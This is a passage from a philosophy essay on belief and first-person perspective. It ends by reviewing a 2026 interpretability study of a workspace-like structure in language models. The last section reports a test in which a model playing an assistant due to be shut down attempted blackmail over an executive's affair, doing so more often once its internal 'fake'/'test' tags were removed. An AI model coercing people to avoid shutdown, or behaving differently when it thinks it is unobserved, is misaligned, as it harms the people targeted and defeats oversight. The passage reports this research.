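The split-brain case shows that one body does not guarantee one workspace. Shanahan could accept that there are two subjects, each with the viewpoint of the same body, but then the body would explain why each subject has a viewpoint and not how many subjects there are. Baars's answer has a different problem. Both hemispheres may keep the patient's earlier values and habits yet disagree about whether there is a key on the table, and two sisters with the same upbringing and values are still two believers. A similar case might be possible in software. Researchers reported a workspace-like structure in a language model in 2026, and in *External commentary on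 Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could host two such workspaces that sometimes disagree.

Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have judgements of its own, using cases like the following. A housing committee will buy a building only if the roof and the boiler are both sound. Ann thinks both are, Ben thinks only the roof is, and Cal thinks only the boiler is. If the committee votes on each question separately, it will conclude by two votes to one that the roof is sound, and likewise the boiler, so it will buy a building that Ben and Cal would each reject. The notice board does not produce such a judgement, because the members could all read that the roof is sound and go home to make their own plans. The committee needs a procedure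 that commits it to a conclusion and to acting on it.

"The bridge is 20 metres ahead" may be true of the robot by the river and false of the one at the station. The robots could solve this by naming places, as the callers to the radio station do, but that would not determine whether there is one believer or two. If the robots work for different companies and use the workspace as drivers use traffic reports, they are two believers with a common source of news. If a single plan governs both, so that one robot waits at the ferry because the other has found the bridge closed, it is more natural to speak of one system with two bodies. Shanahan would deny that this system is a conscious subject. In a note, he rejects the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that there could be conscious "distributed beings" with widely scattered sense organs.

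### The charge of circularity

For both the committee and the robots, the number of believers seems to depend on what acts as a unit. This may help Levy, whose answer otherwise looks circular. He explains how a content becomes available to an agent by pointing to the systems that constitute the agent, which presupposes that there is an agent. A definition in his earlier book also presupposes this. As Caruso reports, information is "personally available" in Levy's sense when the agent can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning. Neither the explanation nor the definition would help someone find out whether the robots were one agent or two.

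One way to break the circle is to count a group of systems as an agent if together they control a single course of behaviour over time. We can look for signs of this without first deciding which beliefs belong to which system. When one system adopts a plan, the others should adjust to it. When two of them favour incompatible movements, something should resolve the conflict before the body moves. A decision made one day should still constrain behaviour the next. Once we know which systems work together like this, we can ask what they jointly take to be true.

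Dennett similarly tries to construct an "I" from subpersonal parts, no single one of which is the person. In his model, a control component queries a short-term memory store. It may then censor the answer, interpret it or draw inferences from it before sending a command to the speech system. A content must enter the store to be reported, but entering it does not guarantee a report.

Parks's drive is a problem for the proposal. He steered, braked and found the right house, so for 23 kilometres something was controlling his body as a unit. If that is enough for agency, there was an agent at the wheel, and perhaps it had beliefs about where to turn. Levy's point about scripts suggests the reply that the control was unified only within narrow limits, because almost nothing else Parks knew or cared about could affect it. Unified control should therefore mean control that is open to whatever the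 system's other parts can contribute. This definition is close to inferential integration, but it is not circular, because we can test for openness by changing what one part registers and observing whether the others respond.

Control can also be more or less unified. Split-brain patients' hands usually don't work against each other in daily life, since both hemispheres get information from the same body and surroundings. By this test, such a patient is one agent for most purposes and comes closer to being two when an experimenter gives each hemisphere different information. In the laboratory, there may be no exact number of believers. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a belief must always have a definite owner, but it describes the patient better than insisting on one or two.

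The proposal identifies which system would hold a given content as its belief if that system met the other requirements. Unified control alone is not enough to make a system a believer. A thermostat, for example, can control a building's heating for years without believing anything.

### Whether a believer needs a body

Shanahan notes that his 2005 paper is concerned with consciousness and not cognition, so its argument does not exclude believers without bodies. His later book puts embodiment at the centre of cognition too. He argues there that cognition arose because it improves an animal's behaviour by intervening in the loop between sensing and moving, and that the workspace brings the whole person or animal to bear on the situation. This is a good reason to study animal minds through what their bodies do. It does not follow that every belief needs a body, since an ability can outgrow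 the purpose for which it evolved, as when people come to believe that there are infinitely many primes.

A body helps unify an animal's control by giving its processes a common purpose, a shared way to refer to things and one set of muscles to compete for. In the accounts program, the task provides the common purpose, account numbers fix what the parts' messages refer to, and there is only one set of books to amend. If the payroll and tax routines have different figures for someone's salary, the program has to settle on one before it can make the payment. So its lack of a body is no reason to deny that it is a single system that could have beliefs of its own.

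Dehaene and colleagues also mention two things that a language model lacks: a body that can produce signals of pleasure or pain, and a lasting memory of past episodes. They think it therefore probably has no sense of the continuity of the self. The lack of pleasure and pain seems to matter more for experience than for belief. Memory matters for belief because controlling behaviour over time depends on it, but the period can be short. Shanahan counts patients with severe amnesia as conscious subjects, even though they may have lost their selves in an autobiographical sense. Such a patient can look out of the window, believe that it is raining and pick up an umbrella, though she will have forgotten the rain by evening.

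People with complete paralysis have beliefs but cannot act on them by moving, so the definition by unified control has to count mental actions as well, such as deciding which question to think about next. A reasoner without a body can then qualify more easily if it directs its own inquiries rather than running through a fixed list.

Some beliefs do seem to require the believer to have a location. The accounts program might learn the coordinates of a path and come to believe that there is a snake on the path. But it could not correctly believe, as the walker does, that the snake is two metres in front of it, because nothing is in front of the program.

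## What a first-person epistemic perspective requires

The walker could not believe that there is a snake two metres in front of *her* without having a location, but there is more to a first-person perspective on what is true than that. Philosophers use the phrase for at least three things. From least to most demanding, they are:

1. Some of the system's contents concern where it is, what time it is there, or which thing it is.
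2. The system is sensitive to what it does and does not know, so it looks for information when it lacks some.
3. The system ascribes beliefs to itself and can answer for them, by giving reasons for them or giving them up.

"Perspective" can also mean something more like a mood. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a glass of water that looks promising to an optimist and disappointing to a pessimist. Pae built a simulated agent with a slowly changing internal state that affects everything it does, and distinguishes this state from belief and metacognition. The distinction seems right, because the optimist and the pessimist can agree about how much water is in the glass.

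### Here, now and me

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

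Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry argues that some beliefs are essentially indexical, because we can no longer explain what the person does if we replace the indexical with another term. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Even seeing himself in a mirror might not have made him stop, because he could have pointed at his reflection and said truly that *he* was making a mess without realizing that he was looking at himself.

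Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" believe different things, since each is thinking about himself. But they are in the same kind of state, which makes each look in his own cart.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, turns cases like this into a general account of belief. He imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds. Since the gods already know which world is theirs, he concludes that what they lack is not knowledge of a proposition.

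On Lewis's account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Even someone with an impersonal belief, such as that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. If Lewis is right, every belief is first-personal in the weakest sense. But believers would not have to think about their own beliefs, since a dog could locate itself near a snake without having any thoughts about its mind. Critics complain that Lewis does not explain what self-ascription is.

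In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), Cappelen and Dever deny that agents need first-person beliefs to act. Their example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid being shot. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot" and wants not to be. Cappelen and Dever think it is enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking will save François. In one of their models, an agent can form intentions about anyone but acts only on those that match something it is able to do. François might intend both that François duck and that the gunman drop his gun, but he can carry out only the first. His abilities therefore determine which intention he acts on, and he does not have to think of himself as "I".

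This does not seem to be how people work. Lewis discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library who has read a biography of himself without realising it. If Lingens read that someone was about to shoot Rudolf Lingens, he probably would not duck. But Cappelen and Dever offer their model as a proof of concept and do not claim that it describes human action. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, at least in the sense he intended. He could be right about people even if an engineer could connect the message "robot 7 is about to hit a barrier" directly to robot 7's brakes.

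Representing where things are relative to the system would help a workspace steer a body. It would not make the workspace's contents beliefs, because a walker can imagine a snake two metres in front of her, just as she can see one there, and she need not believe what she imagines.

### Knowing when one does not know

A system that is sensitive to its own ignorance treats some questions as settled and others as open, which brings it closer to having beliefs. Some animals appear to do this. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, either had to take a memory test on it or could choose between the test and a smaller but certain reward. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they tended to decline when they had forgotten. Because they had to choose before the test appeared, they cannot have been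 reacting to how hard it looked.

Human infants do something similar. Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider had 20-month-olds point to where a toy was hidden, and found that the infants asked a parent for help in ways that reduced their mistakes.

Neither result shows that monkeys or infants think "I don't know". The strength of a memory could lead a monkey to take or decline the test even if the monkey has no concept of memory. Responding to memory strength in this way is a form of the self-monitoring that Dehaene and his colleagues call C2, and it would give a workspace a way to direct inquiry. The delivery robot that stopped relying on a year-old notice and asked whether the bridge was open already had a simple version of this self-monitoring.

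### Looking outward to find out what one thinks

People can also say what they believe, and Gareth Evans pointed out that they usually do so without looking inward. If someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the same things he would if asked whether there will be one. When people ascribe beliefs to themselves, he wrote, their eyes are "so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward"; *Eyes Directed Outwards*, by Conlan, Merlo and Wright, quotes the passage. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", because the person seems to look through the belief to the world.

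It is puzzling that this method works. The politics of Eastern Europe do not seem to be evidence about anyone's state of mind, and the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) notes that Evans did little to explain why the resulting self-ascriptions count as knowledge. Alex Byrne offers an explanation in Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He thinks that people follow a simple pattern of inference:

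p
So, I believe that p

Inferring "I believe that it is raining" from "it is raining" is a bad argument, since many things are true that any given person does not believe. But nobody can infer from a premise without believing it, so anyone who makes this inference does believe that it is raining, and their conclusion is true. This holds even if the premise is false and the person has no good reason to believe it. In an example Byrne takes from André Gallois, a man believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so. If he infers that he believes this, he is right, even though he probably won't meet the stranger.

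One objection is that considering whether something is true may give a person a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Someone who has never thought about a third world war may form an opinion on the spot. Byrne answers that people often already have an answer and need only recall it. A person who remembers that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii can conclude that she believes it without reopening the question. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains, the method cannot distinguish a judgement someone has just made from a belief she already had. Standing beliefs raise another difficulty. Schwitzgebel's driver, Ben, would have sincerely said he believed the bridge was shut, yet he still drove to it.

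Matthew Boyle objects that Byrne's inference would look crazy to the person making it. He thinks a rational person who consciously believes something is already tacitly aware of treating it as settled rather than as a hypothesis she still has to examine. She can make this awareness explicit by saying "I believe it", but in doing so she does not discover a new fact about herself.

Richard Moran connects transparency with responsibility. Someone who asks why a woman has a headache wants to know its cause, but someone who asks why she believes there will be a war wants her reasons for expecting one. If she finds none, she should stop believing it. Moran argues that rational thought would be impossible unless people could assume that their reasons shape their beliefs, and that they are therefore entitled to say what they believe by considering what there is reason to believe. Lucy O'Brien replies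 that Moran expects a lot of ordinary people, who would have to understand how their deliberation bears on their beliefs before they could say what they think.

### Reading out the workspace

A system could also find out what it "believes" by inspecting its workspace. Suppose one system says "I believe that p" whenever p is in its workspace, and another considers whether p is true. They would often disagree:

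| Situation | System that reads out its workspace | System that considers whether p is true |
|---|---|---|
| It supposes that the rent will rise, to plan a budget | Says it believes the rent will rise | Finds no evidence of a rise and says it does not believe it |
| It broadcasts the question whether the bridge is closed | Says it believes the bridge is closed | Says it does not know |
| It has stored the fact that the ferry takes an hour, but is not thinking about it | Says it does not believe this | Recalls the fact and says it believes it |
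| It learns that the notice about the bridge is a year old | Says it believes the bridge is closed for as long as this stays in the workspace | Says it is no longer sure |

An engineer could improve the first system by having it check how it is using each content and search its memory as well as its workspace. It would then say "I believe that p" only when it was using p as settled outside any supposition. Its answers might become very accurate. But if someone asked why it believed the bridge was closed, it could only describe its own condition, as a doctor might describe a patient's, whereas the second system would mention the notice.

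A self-description can also be wrong about the attitude it describes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes the therapist, but she actually trusts her mother. Similarly, a system might report believing that a bridge is closed while planning every route across it.

A system can use Byrne's method to reach "I believe that p" only if it already believes p, so the self-ascription cannot be what turns p into a belief. Beliefs must also come first if Carruthers is right that people learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. Some philosophers reverse this order for certain cases. Annalisa Coliva, for example, argues that taking oneself to believe something can amount to believing it. But someone who tells herself that she believes her friend is innocent, yet still locks up the silver when he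 visits, does not seem to believe it.

### A model of one's own attention

Reading out the workspace is close to a proposal from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), he imagines a man named Bob looking at an apple. Global workspace theory can explain why Bob says there is an apple in front of him, because information about the apple passes from his visual areas to his speech areas. Graziano objects that the theory does not explain why Bob also says he has a subjective experience of the apple, because the information in the workspace is "all about the apple".

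He argues that people can make claims only about things their brains have information about. Nobody can describe the pattern of blood flow in their own brain by introspection because, as far as anyone knows, the brain does not represent it in a form available to speech. So if Bob says that he is aware of the apple, his brain must represent him as aware of it.

Graziano's solution is a model of attention called the attention schema. The brain keeps a simplified model of the arm to help control it, and he thinks the brain models its own attention for the same reason. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals, and depicts attention as something like a mind taking hold of an object. When this information reaches the workspace along with the information about the apple, Bob says he is aware of the apple. Graziano also describes a version in which the brain models its workspace. He regards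 the two versions as the same theory, because contents enter the workspace through attention.

A model of their own attention may explain how people come to describe themselves as aware, but it does not give them a perspective on what is true. Bob can attend as closely to an apple he is imagining as to one he sees, and an accurate model of his attention would represent him as attending in both cases. From a model of his workspace, he could learn only that an apple was in it. The attention model's function is to help control attention, which it could do without distinguishing beliefs from daydreams.

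Belief may not need such a model anyway. If Byrne is right, Bob can go from "there is an apple" to "I believe that there is an apple" using only information about the apple and the concept of belief. It is less clear that he could reach "I am experiencing an apple" this way, because he might know about the apple from memory, though Byrne thinks transparency extends to perception too. Graziano's example of blood flow also suggests that Bob could believe there was an apple, and reach for it, even if nothing in his brain represented him as a believer.

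### Moore's paradox and self-blindness

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The two halves do not contradict each other, since it can rain without a person believing it. She can sensibly say afterwards, "It was raining, but I didn't believe it", but she cannot sensibly make the same judgment about herself in the present.

A robot could easily end up in this position. Suppose its rain sensor leads it to store "it is raining", while a faulty monitor reports that the robot has no belief about the weather. As with the year-old notice, a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong. A person who has just judged that it is raining does not need to consult a monitor. Nicholas Silins argues that the judgement itself justifies her in thinking she believes it, and that she ignores this justification if she denies the belief.

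Sydney Shoemaker used Moore's paradox to argue that rational people must be able to know what they believe. He imagines a "self-blind" person who is perfectly rational and has the concept of belief, but can discover her own beliefs only as she would discover another person's, by observing what she says and does. Shoemaker argues that she would make absurd judgements of the kind Moore described. She would also be unable to tell others what she believed, so she could not cooperate with them. And she would be a stranger to herself, for instance watching herself take an aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. He concludes that self-blindness is impossible for a rational person with the relevant concepts, because these failures are incompatible with being rational.

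Shoemaker's explanation is that, for such a person, believing that it is raining partly consists in believing that she believes it. She does not form the second belief through a separate act of inner observation.

Some of these consequences do not follow. People mostly share their beliefs by saying "it's raining", not "I believe that it's raining", and a self-blind person could do that too. Gallois gives a different argument that self-blindness would make a person irrational. He imagines a creationist who comes to accept evolution without ever having known that he was a creationist. Since this man cannot recall *believing* yesterday that life was six thousand years old, Gallois thinks he will recall that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what he believes now. Byrne replies that the man will not recall this. He will have lost the old belief and gained a new one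 without noticing that he has changed his mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that arguments like Shoemaker's rely on a standard of rationality too high for actual people, who often fail to notice what they believe. Shoemaker's argument also applies only to thinkers who have the concept of belief, so even if it succeeds, it does not show that a creature without this concept has no beliefs.

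### Reviewing one's own beliefs

Tyler Burge ties self-knowledge to what he calls critical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* defines this as reasoning "that occurs while aware of one's reasons as reasons". A mathematician reasons critically when she asks whether she has really shown that a lemma holds or has only been assuming it. Burge's argument runs roughly as follows:

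1. Critical reasoners review their beliefs and reasons, and correct them when necessary.
2. To do this, they must make judgements about which beliefs and reasons they have.
3. If they were not entitled to these judgements, their reviews could not give them good reason to correct anything.
4. People do reason critically, so they are entitled to such judgements.

The argument needs the first person because, according to Burge, when someone reviews her own beliefs, the reviewing perspective and the one under review must be connected so that a bad verdict immediately gives her reason to change her mind. Sorgiovanni, in *The Agential Point of View*, calls this connection "normative directness" and defends Burge's claim that critical reasoning requires it. Suppose a philosopher marking an anonymous essay finds its argument for a conclusion hopeless. At first, this gives her a reason to give the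 essay a low mark. If she later realises that the essay is an old one of her own, and that she still believes the conclusion for the same reason, she has an immediate reason to reconsider her belief.

Perry's shopper had a similar problem, because he knew that someone ought to fix the sack but not that it was him. Cappelen and Dever's answer to Perry suggests a reply to Burge. An engineer could build a robot, robot 7, to drop its belief about the bridge whenever it concluded "robot 7's belief about the bridge has no support". The robot would not need to think that the belief was its own. Burge could answer that the robot would not be dropping the belief for a reason, since from its own point of view the verdict would be only a fact about some robot. Deciding between these replies is hard without settling what it takes to act for a reason, a problem that Boghossian's account of inference also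 ran into.

*Deliberation and the First Person* gives a different argument against Burge. It agrees that people need the concept "I" to control their actions reflectively but denies that they need it to control their beliefs this way. When someone deliberates about whether to leave, the question is what *she* should do, and the answer may be different for someone else. But she can deliberate about whether the bridge is closed by thinking only about the bridge.

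This seems right about ordinary revision. The robot that stopped relying on the old notice did not have to represent itself as having believed that the bridge was closed. Critical reasoning allows a different kind of correction. If the mathematician realises that she makes careless mistakes late at night, she can recheck everything she concluded after midnight, on any subject. The proofs may show no sign of error, so she has to think of the conclusions as hers and remember how she reached them.

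### Whether this asks too much

Donald Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs at all without having the concept of belief. One version of his argument is:

1. A believer must understand that what he believes might be false.
2. To understand this, he must distinguish how things are from how he believes them to be.
3. Anyone who can draw this distinction has the concept of belief.
4. So every believer has the concept of belief.

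Davidson illustrates this with surprise. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds no coin, he is surprised because he notices that things are not as he believed. Noticing this involves a belief about his earlier belief. Davidson also held that only creatures with language could have the concept of belief, so he concluded that other animals have no beliefs.

In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up an oak tree, although the cat has gone up a maple. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes, since the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight or the tree the cat went up last time, and nothing the dog does seems to show which description captures its thought. But at most this shows that the dog's belief is less specific than the words we use to describe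 it.

The first premise is the weakest part of the argument. A belief must be capable of being false, and something must keep it responsive to evidence, but the believer may not have to understand any of this. Byrne describes an animal that lacks the concept of belief and gets compelling evidence against something it believes. It loses the old belief and acquires a new one without thinking about the change. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, it will run to the maple, and it can correct its mistake this way without thinking that it was mistaken.

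Davidson could reply that the dog has only adjusted its behaviour, as a thermostat does, and that surprise requires more. But infants look longer at events that seem impossible, such as one solid object passing through another. If he denies that this is real surprise because infants lack the concept of belief, his coin example assumes the conclusion it was meant to support. The thermostat comparison is also weak, since a dog can combine what it has learned about the cat with much other information, such as where the gate is.

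The problem is worse with older children. Children generally seem to grasp the basics of other people's beliefs at around four. *Self Ascriptions* (2015) reports that they become explicitly aware of their own attitudes after five, and that before seven or eight they often cannot identify what they were thinking a short time earlier. A three-year-old can tell her father that there is a snake on the path, conclude that the dog is in danger, and calm down when he shows her that it is a hose. On Davidson's view, she may not yet believe any of this. He admitted that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between having no thoughts and having fully formed ones, but "belief" seems to describe her state well enough.

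Burge similarly opposes "hyper-intellectualistic" theories of knowledge, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Cognition through Understanding*. On these theories, people know something only if they can offer reasons or evidence for it. Burge objects that this denies knowledge to young children and higher animals. He distinguishes justification from entitlement, which a creature can have without understanding it. A child may therefore be entitled to believe what she sees before she can explain why she should trust her eyes.

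This suggests a compromise on which a creature can have beliefs without ascribing them to itself, but must ascribe them to itself to reason critically. This view keeps what is plausible in Burge's argument about critical reasoning and explains why adults can answer for their beliefs in ways that infants and animals cannot. It also allows for a long period in childhood when someone has many beliefs but little ability to review them.

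A broadcast content can therefore be a belief without being prefaced by "I believe that". The system must treat the content as settled and reopen the question when the evidence changes, which is easier if it has some sensitivity to its own ignorance. The walker's dog can believe that a hose on the path is a snake, then stop believing it after sniffing the hose. The walker can also evaluate her own judgment. After making the same mistake three times in a week, she can conclude that she is too quick to see snakes and look twice next time.

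## Evidence from a workspace found in language models

Researchers can't replace "snake" with "hose" in a walker's workspace and see what else changes in her mind, but they can now do something close to this with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers reported that many people thought standard language models had no global workspace, though he added that engineers could build one in. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that training had produced something like a workspace without anyone designing it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

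The researchers studied access, not belief, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. But because they could change the workspace's contents and observe the effects, their experiments bear on most of the requirements for belief.

### How the lens works

A language model divides text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers (its activity at that point) and updates the list in a series of layers. The numbers in the last layer determine which token the model is likely to produce next, but those in the middle layers are hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues' "Jacobian lens" translates them into words.

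A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each input to a calculation changes each output. The researchers build and use the lens for a given layer in three steps:

1. They calculate how a small change in the layer's activity at one token would change the last layer's activity at that token and at every later one.
2. They average the results over many tokens in 1,000 passages of text, which gives one table for the layer.
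3. They multiply the layer's activity on a new piece of text by this table, then use the model's own final step to convert the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

A word's score therefore reflects how strongly the current activity would push the model towards outputting that word, now or later, in an average context.

Averaging across passages can change which word the lens associates with a direction. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three passages, and the score for "eight" by 3, 0 and 0. Someone who looked only at the first passage, which is about legs, would associate the direction with "eight". The averages are 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens associates the direction mainly with "spider".

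Usually only about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. It has meaningful contents only in the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. To swap two words, the researchers measure how far the activity points in each word's direction, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activity unchanged.

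The lens measures what a model is disposed to say. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the lens's readout as an average over the outputs the model anticipates. Actors and novelists are disposed to say many things they do not believe, so a word's appearance in the readout cannot show that the model takes anything to be true. The swaps are more informative because they show how the model uses a given content.

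### Set, stream or workspace

Limited capacity and broadcast have the most direct support of the four workspace conditions. As a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the readout at any one point, and one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words.

To test broadcast, the researchers asked the model for the capital, language and continent of France, and replaced "France" with "China" in exactly the same way each time. The model gave the answer for China to all three questions. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present.

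Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the search, conclude that the models have global availability (C1) and show early signs of self-monitoring (C2). They had also asked for evidence of ignition, and Gurnee and colleagues then fed a model blends of two country names. Activity in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the layers, it settled sharply on one country or the other.

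Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims about these results. The weakest is that the model has a privileged *set* of representations, which it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these form a unified *stream*, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream is a *workspace* in the traditional sense, which connects specialised modules. They find strong evidence for a set and suggestive evidence for a stream, but nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of modules. The difference between a set and a stream matters most for belief, because if contents about arithmetic and contents about stories each had their own separate mechanisms, a model could report both without being able to combine them.

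Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the method makes the main result trivial. The researchers chose directions by their effect on what the model says, and he thinks reasoning and generalisation naturally accompany reportability. If a theory equates consciousness with availability for report, and researchers also use reports to decide what is conscious, the reports will always fit the theory, so no experiment could refute it.

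This is a serious problem for using the lens to detect consciousness. It is less serious for belief, because the definition of the lens did not guarantee the results about silent reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers found the model's representation of an unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

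Hoel also doubts that the structure is general. He cites an outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the division is more gradual in some models, and that their choice of where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc". Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle layers seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

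The exact boundaries are therefore uncertain, but they matter little to the question of belief. *From cacophony to hierarchy* counts the result as a direct instance of a global workspace in a current model, though it is confined to a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers).

### Words without sentences

The lens cannot show whether the workspace contains anything with the structure of a belief. Its readout is a list of single tokens, a view Gurnee and colleagues call a "bag of concepts". If "bridge", "ferry" and "closed" all appear, the list doesn't show whether the bridge or the ferry is closed. The list would be the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", although one can be true when the other is false.

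It can even be unclear which concepts are present, because a term can show up in pieces. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that "photo" might belong to "photoperiodism" (the response of living things to day length) or to some other word.

The model may not share these limits of the lens. A model that correctly answers who bit whom must represent the difference somewhere. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that the workspace might contain separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, and that the lens fails to distinguish them. If so, the model could satisfy Evans's generality constraint in a way the current lens cannot show. If the model instead binds the dog to its role outside the workspace, the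 broadcast contents are only components of propositions.

Nanda and his colleagues found a partial exception in Chinese tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout when the model met ambiguous text, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the researchers pushed the model's activity away from these tokens, it was more likely to miss the joke and recommend eggs as a healthy breakfast. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model's workspace can hold something like a question, as Baars thinks a person's can.

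### Swapping Spanish for French

The evidence on inference is stronger. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language, followed by a question or an instruction. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
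| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Writes in Spanish | Writes in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which now includes a French sentence, changes language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. A single content affected several different conclusions, as a belief about the language would. The last two tasks also depend on the language, but the model hardly used this content for them.

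Another experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the readout although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Such swaps worked for 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues considered whether the direction for "ant" already contained some "6". They found that swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the answer.

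The later step depends on the earlier one, but a learned association between spiders and eight would produce the same result. Arithmetic is a better test of inference because the model has to combine results. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the readout was 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Planning is another good test. When a model had to follow "The soldier marched into the night," with a rhyming line, "fight" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. It then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

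Not all of these findings have been reproduced in other models yet. In Qwen, Nanda's team reproduced the results for translation and recognising misspelled words, but not for poetry or arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in their experiments or because the model is weaker. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy, since a model might get from France to Paris without a real second step. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that process images. In 40 cases, a model had to identify a country from its flag and then answer a question about its capital. Changing the country concept could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well did so more reliably.

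None of these experiments tests revision. When the researchers replace "Spanish" with "French", the model has received no evidence that the passage is in French, and all its real evidence indicates Spanish. Its failure to correct the error is only weak evidence that it can't revise, because the researchers imposed the change throughout the question. To test revision, they could insert a false content once, give the model text that contradicts it, and see whether the content and the conclusions drawn from it both disappear.

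### What "fake" does

People can put contents into a model's workspace without making the model accept them. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" appeared in the readout, along with "imagine" and "thinking", but nothing suggested that the model believed there were any oranges. Telling the model to ignore a concept also made the concept appear more often than not mentioning it at all, though less often than telling the model to think about it. A language model's workspace therefore seems as neutral between attitudes as a person's.

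"Imagine" might mark how the model is treating "orange", much as reality monitoring marks some signals as internally generated. The same could be true of "fake" and "fictional", which appeared in the readout early on in a test involving blackmail. The model played an assistant that learned from a company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day.

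The researchers then removed the directions for these and similar words, such as "simulation", and ran the test 180 times. The model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in only 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent before the removal. It attempted blackmail in 13 of these runs, which it had never done before. This is what one would expect if the tags had been keeping the model from treating the emails as real.

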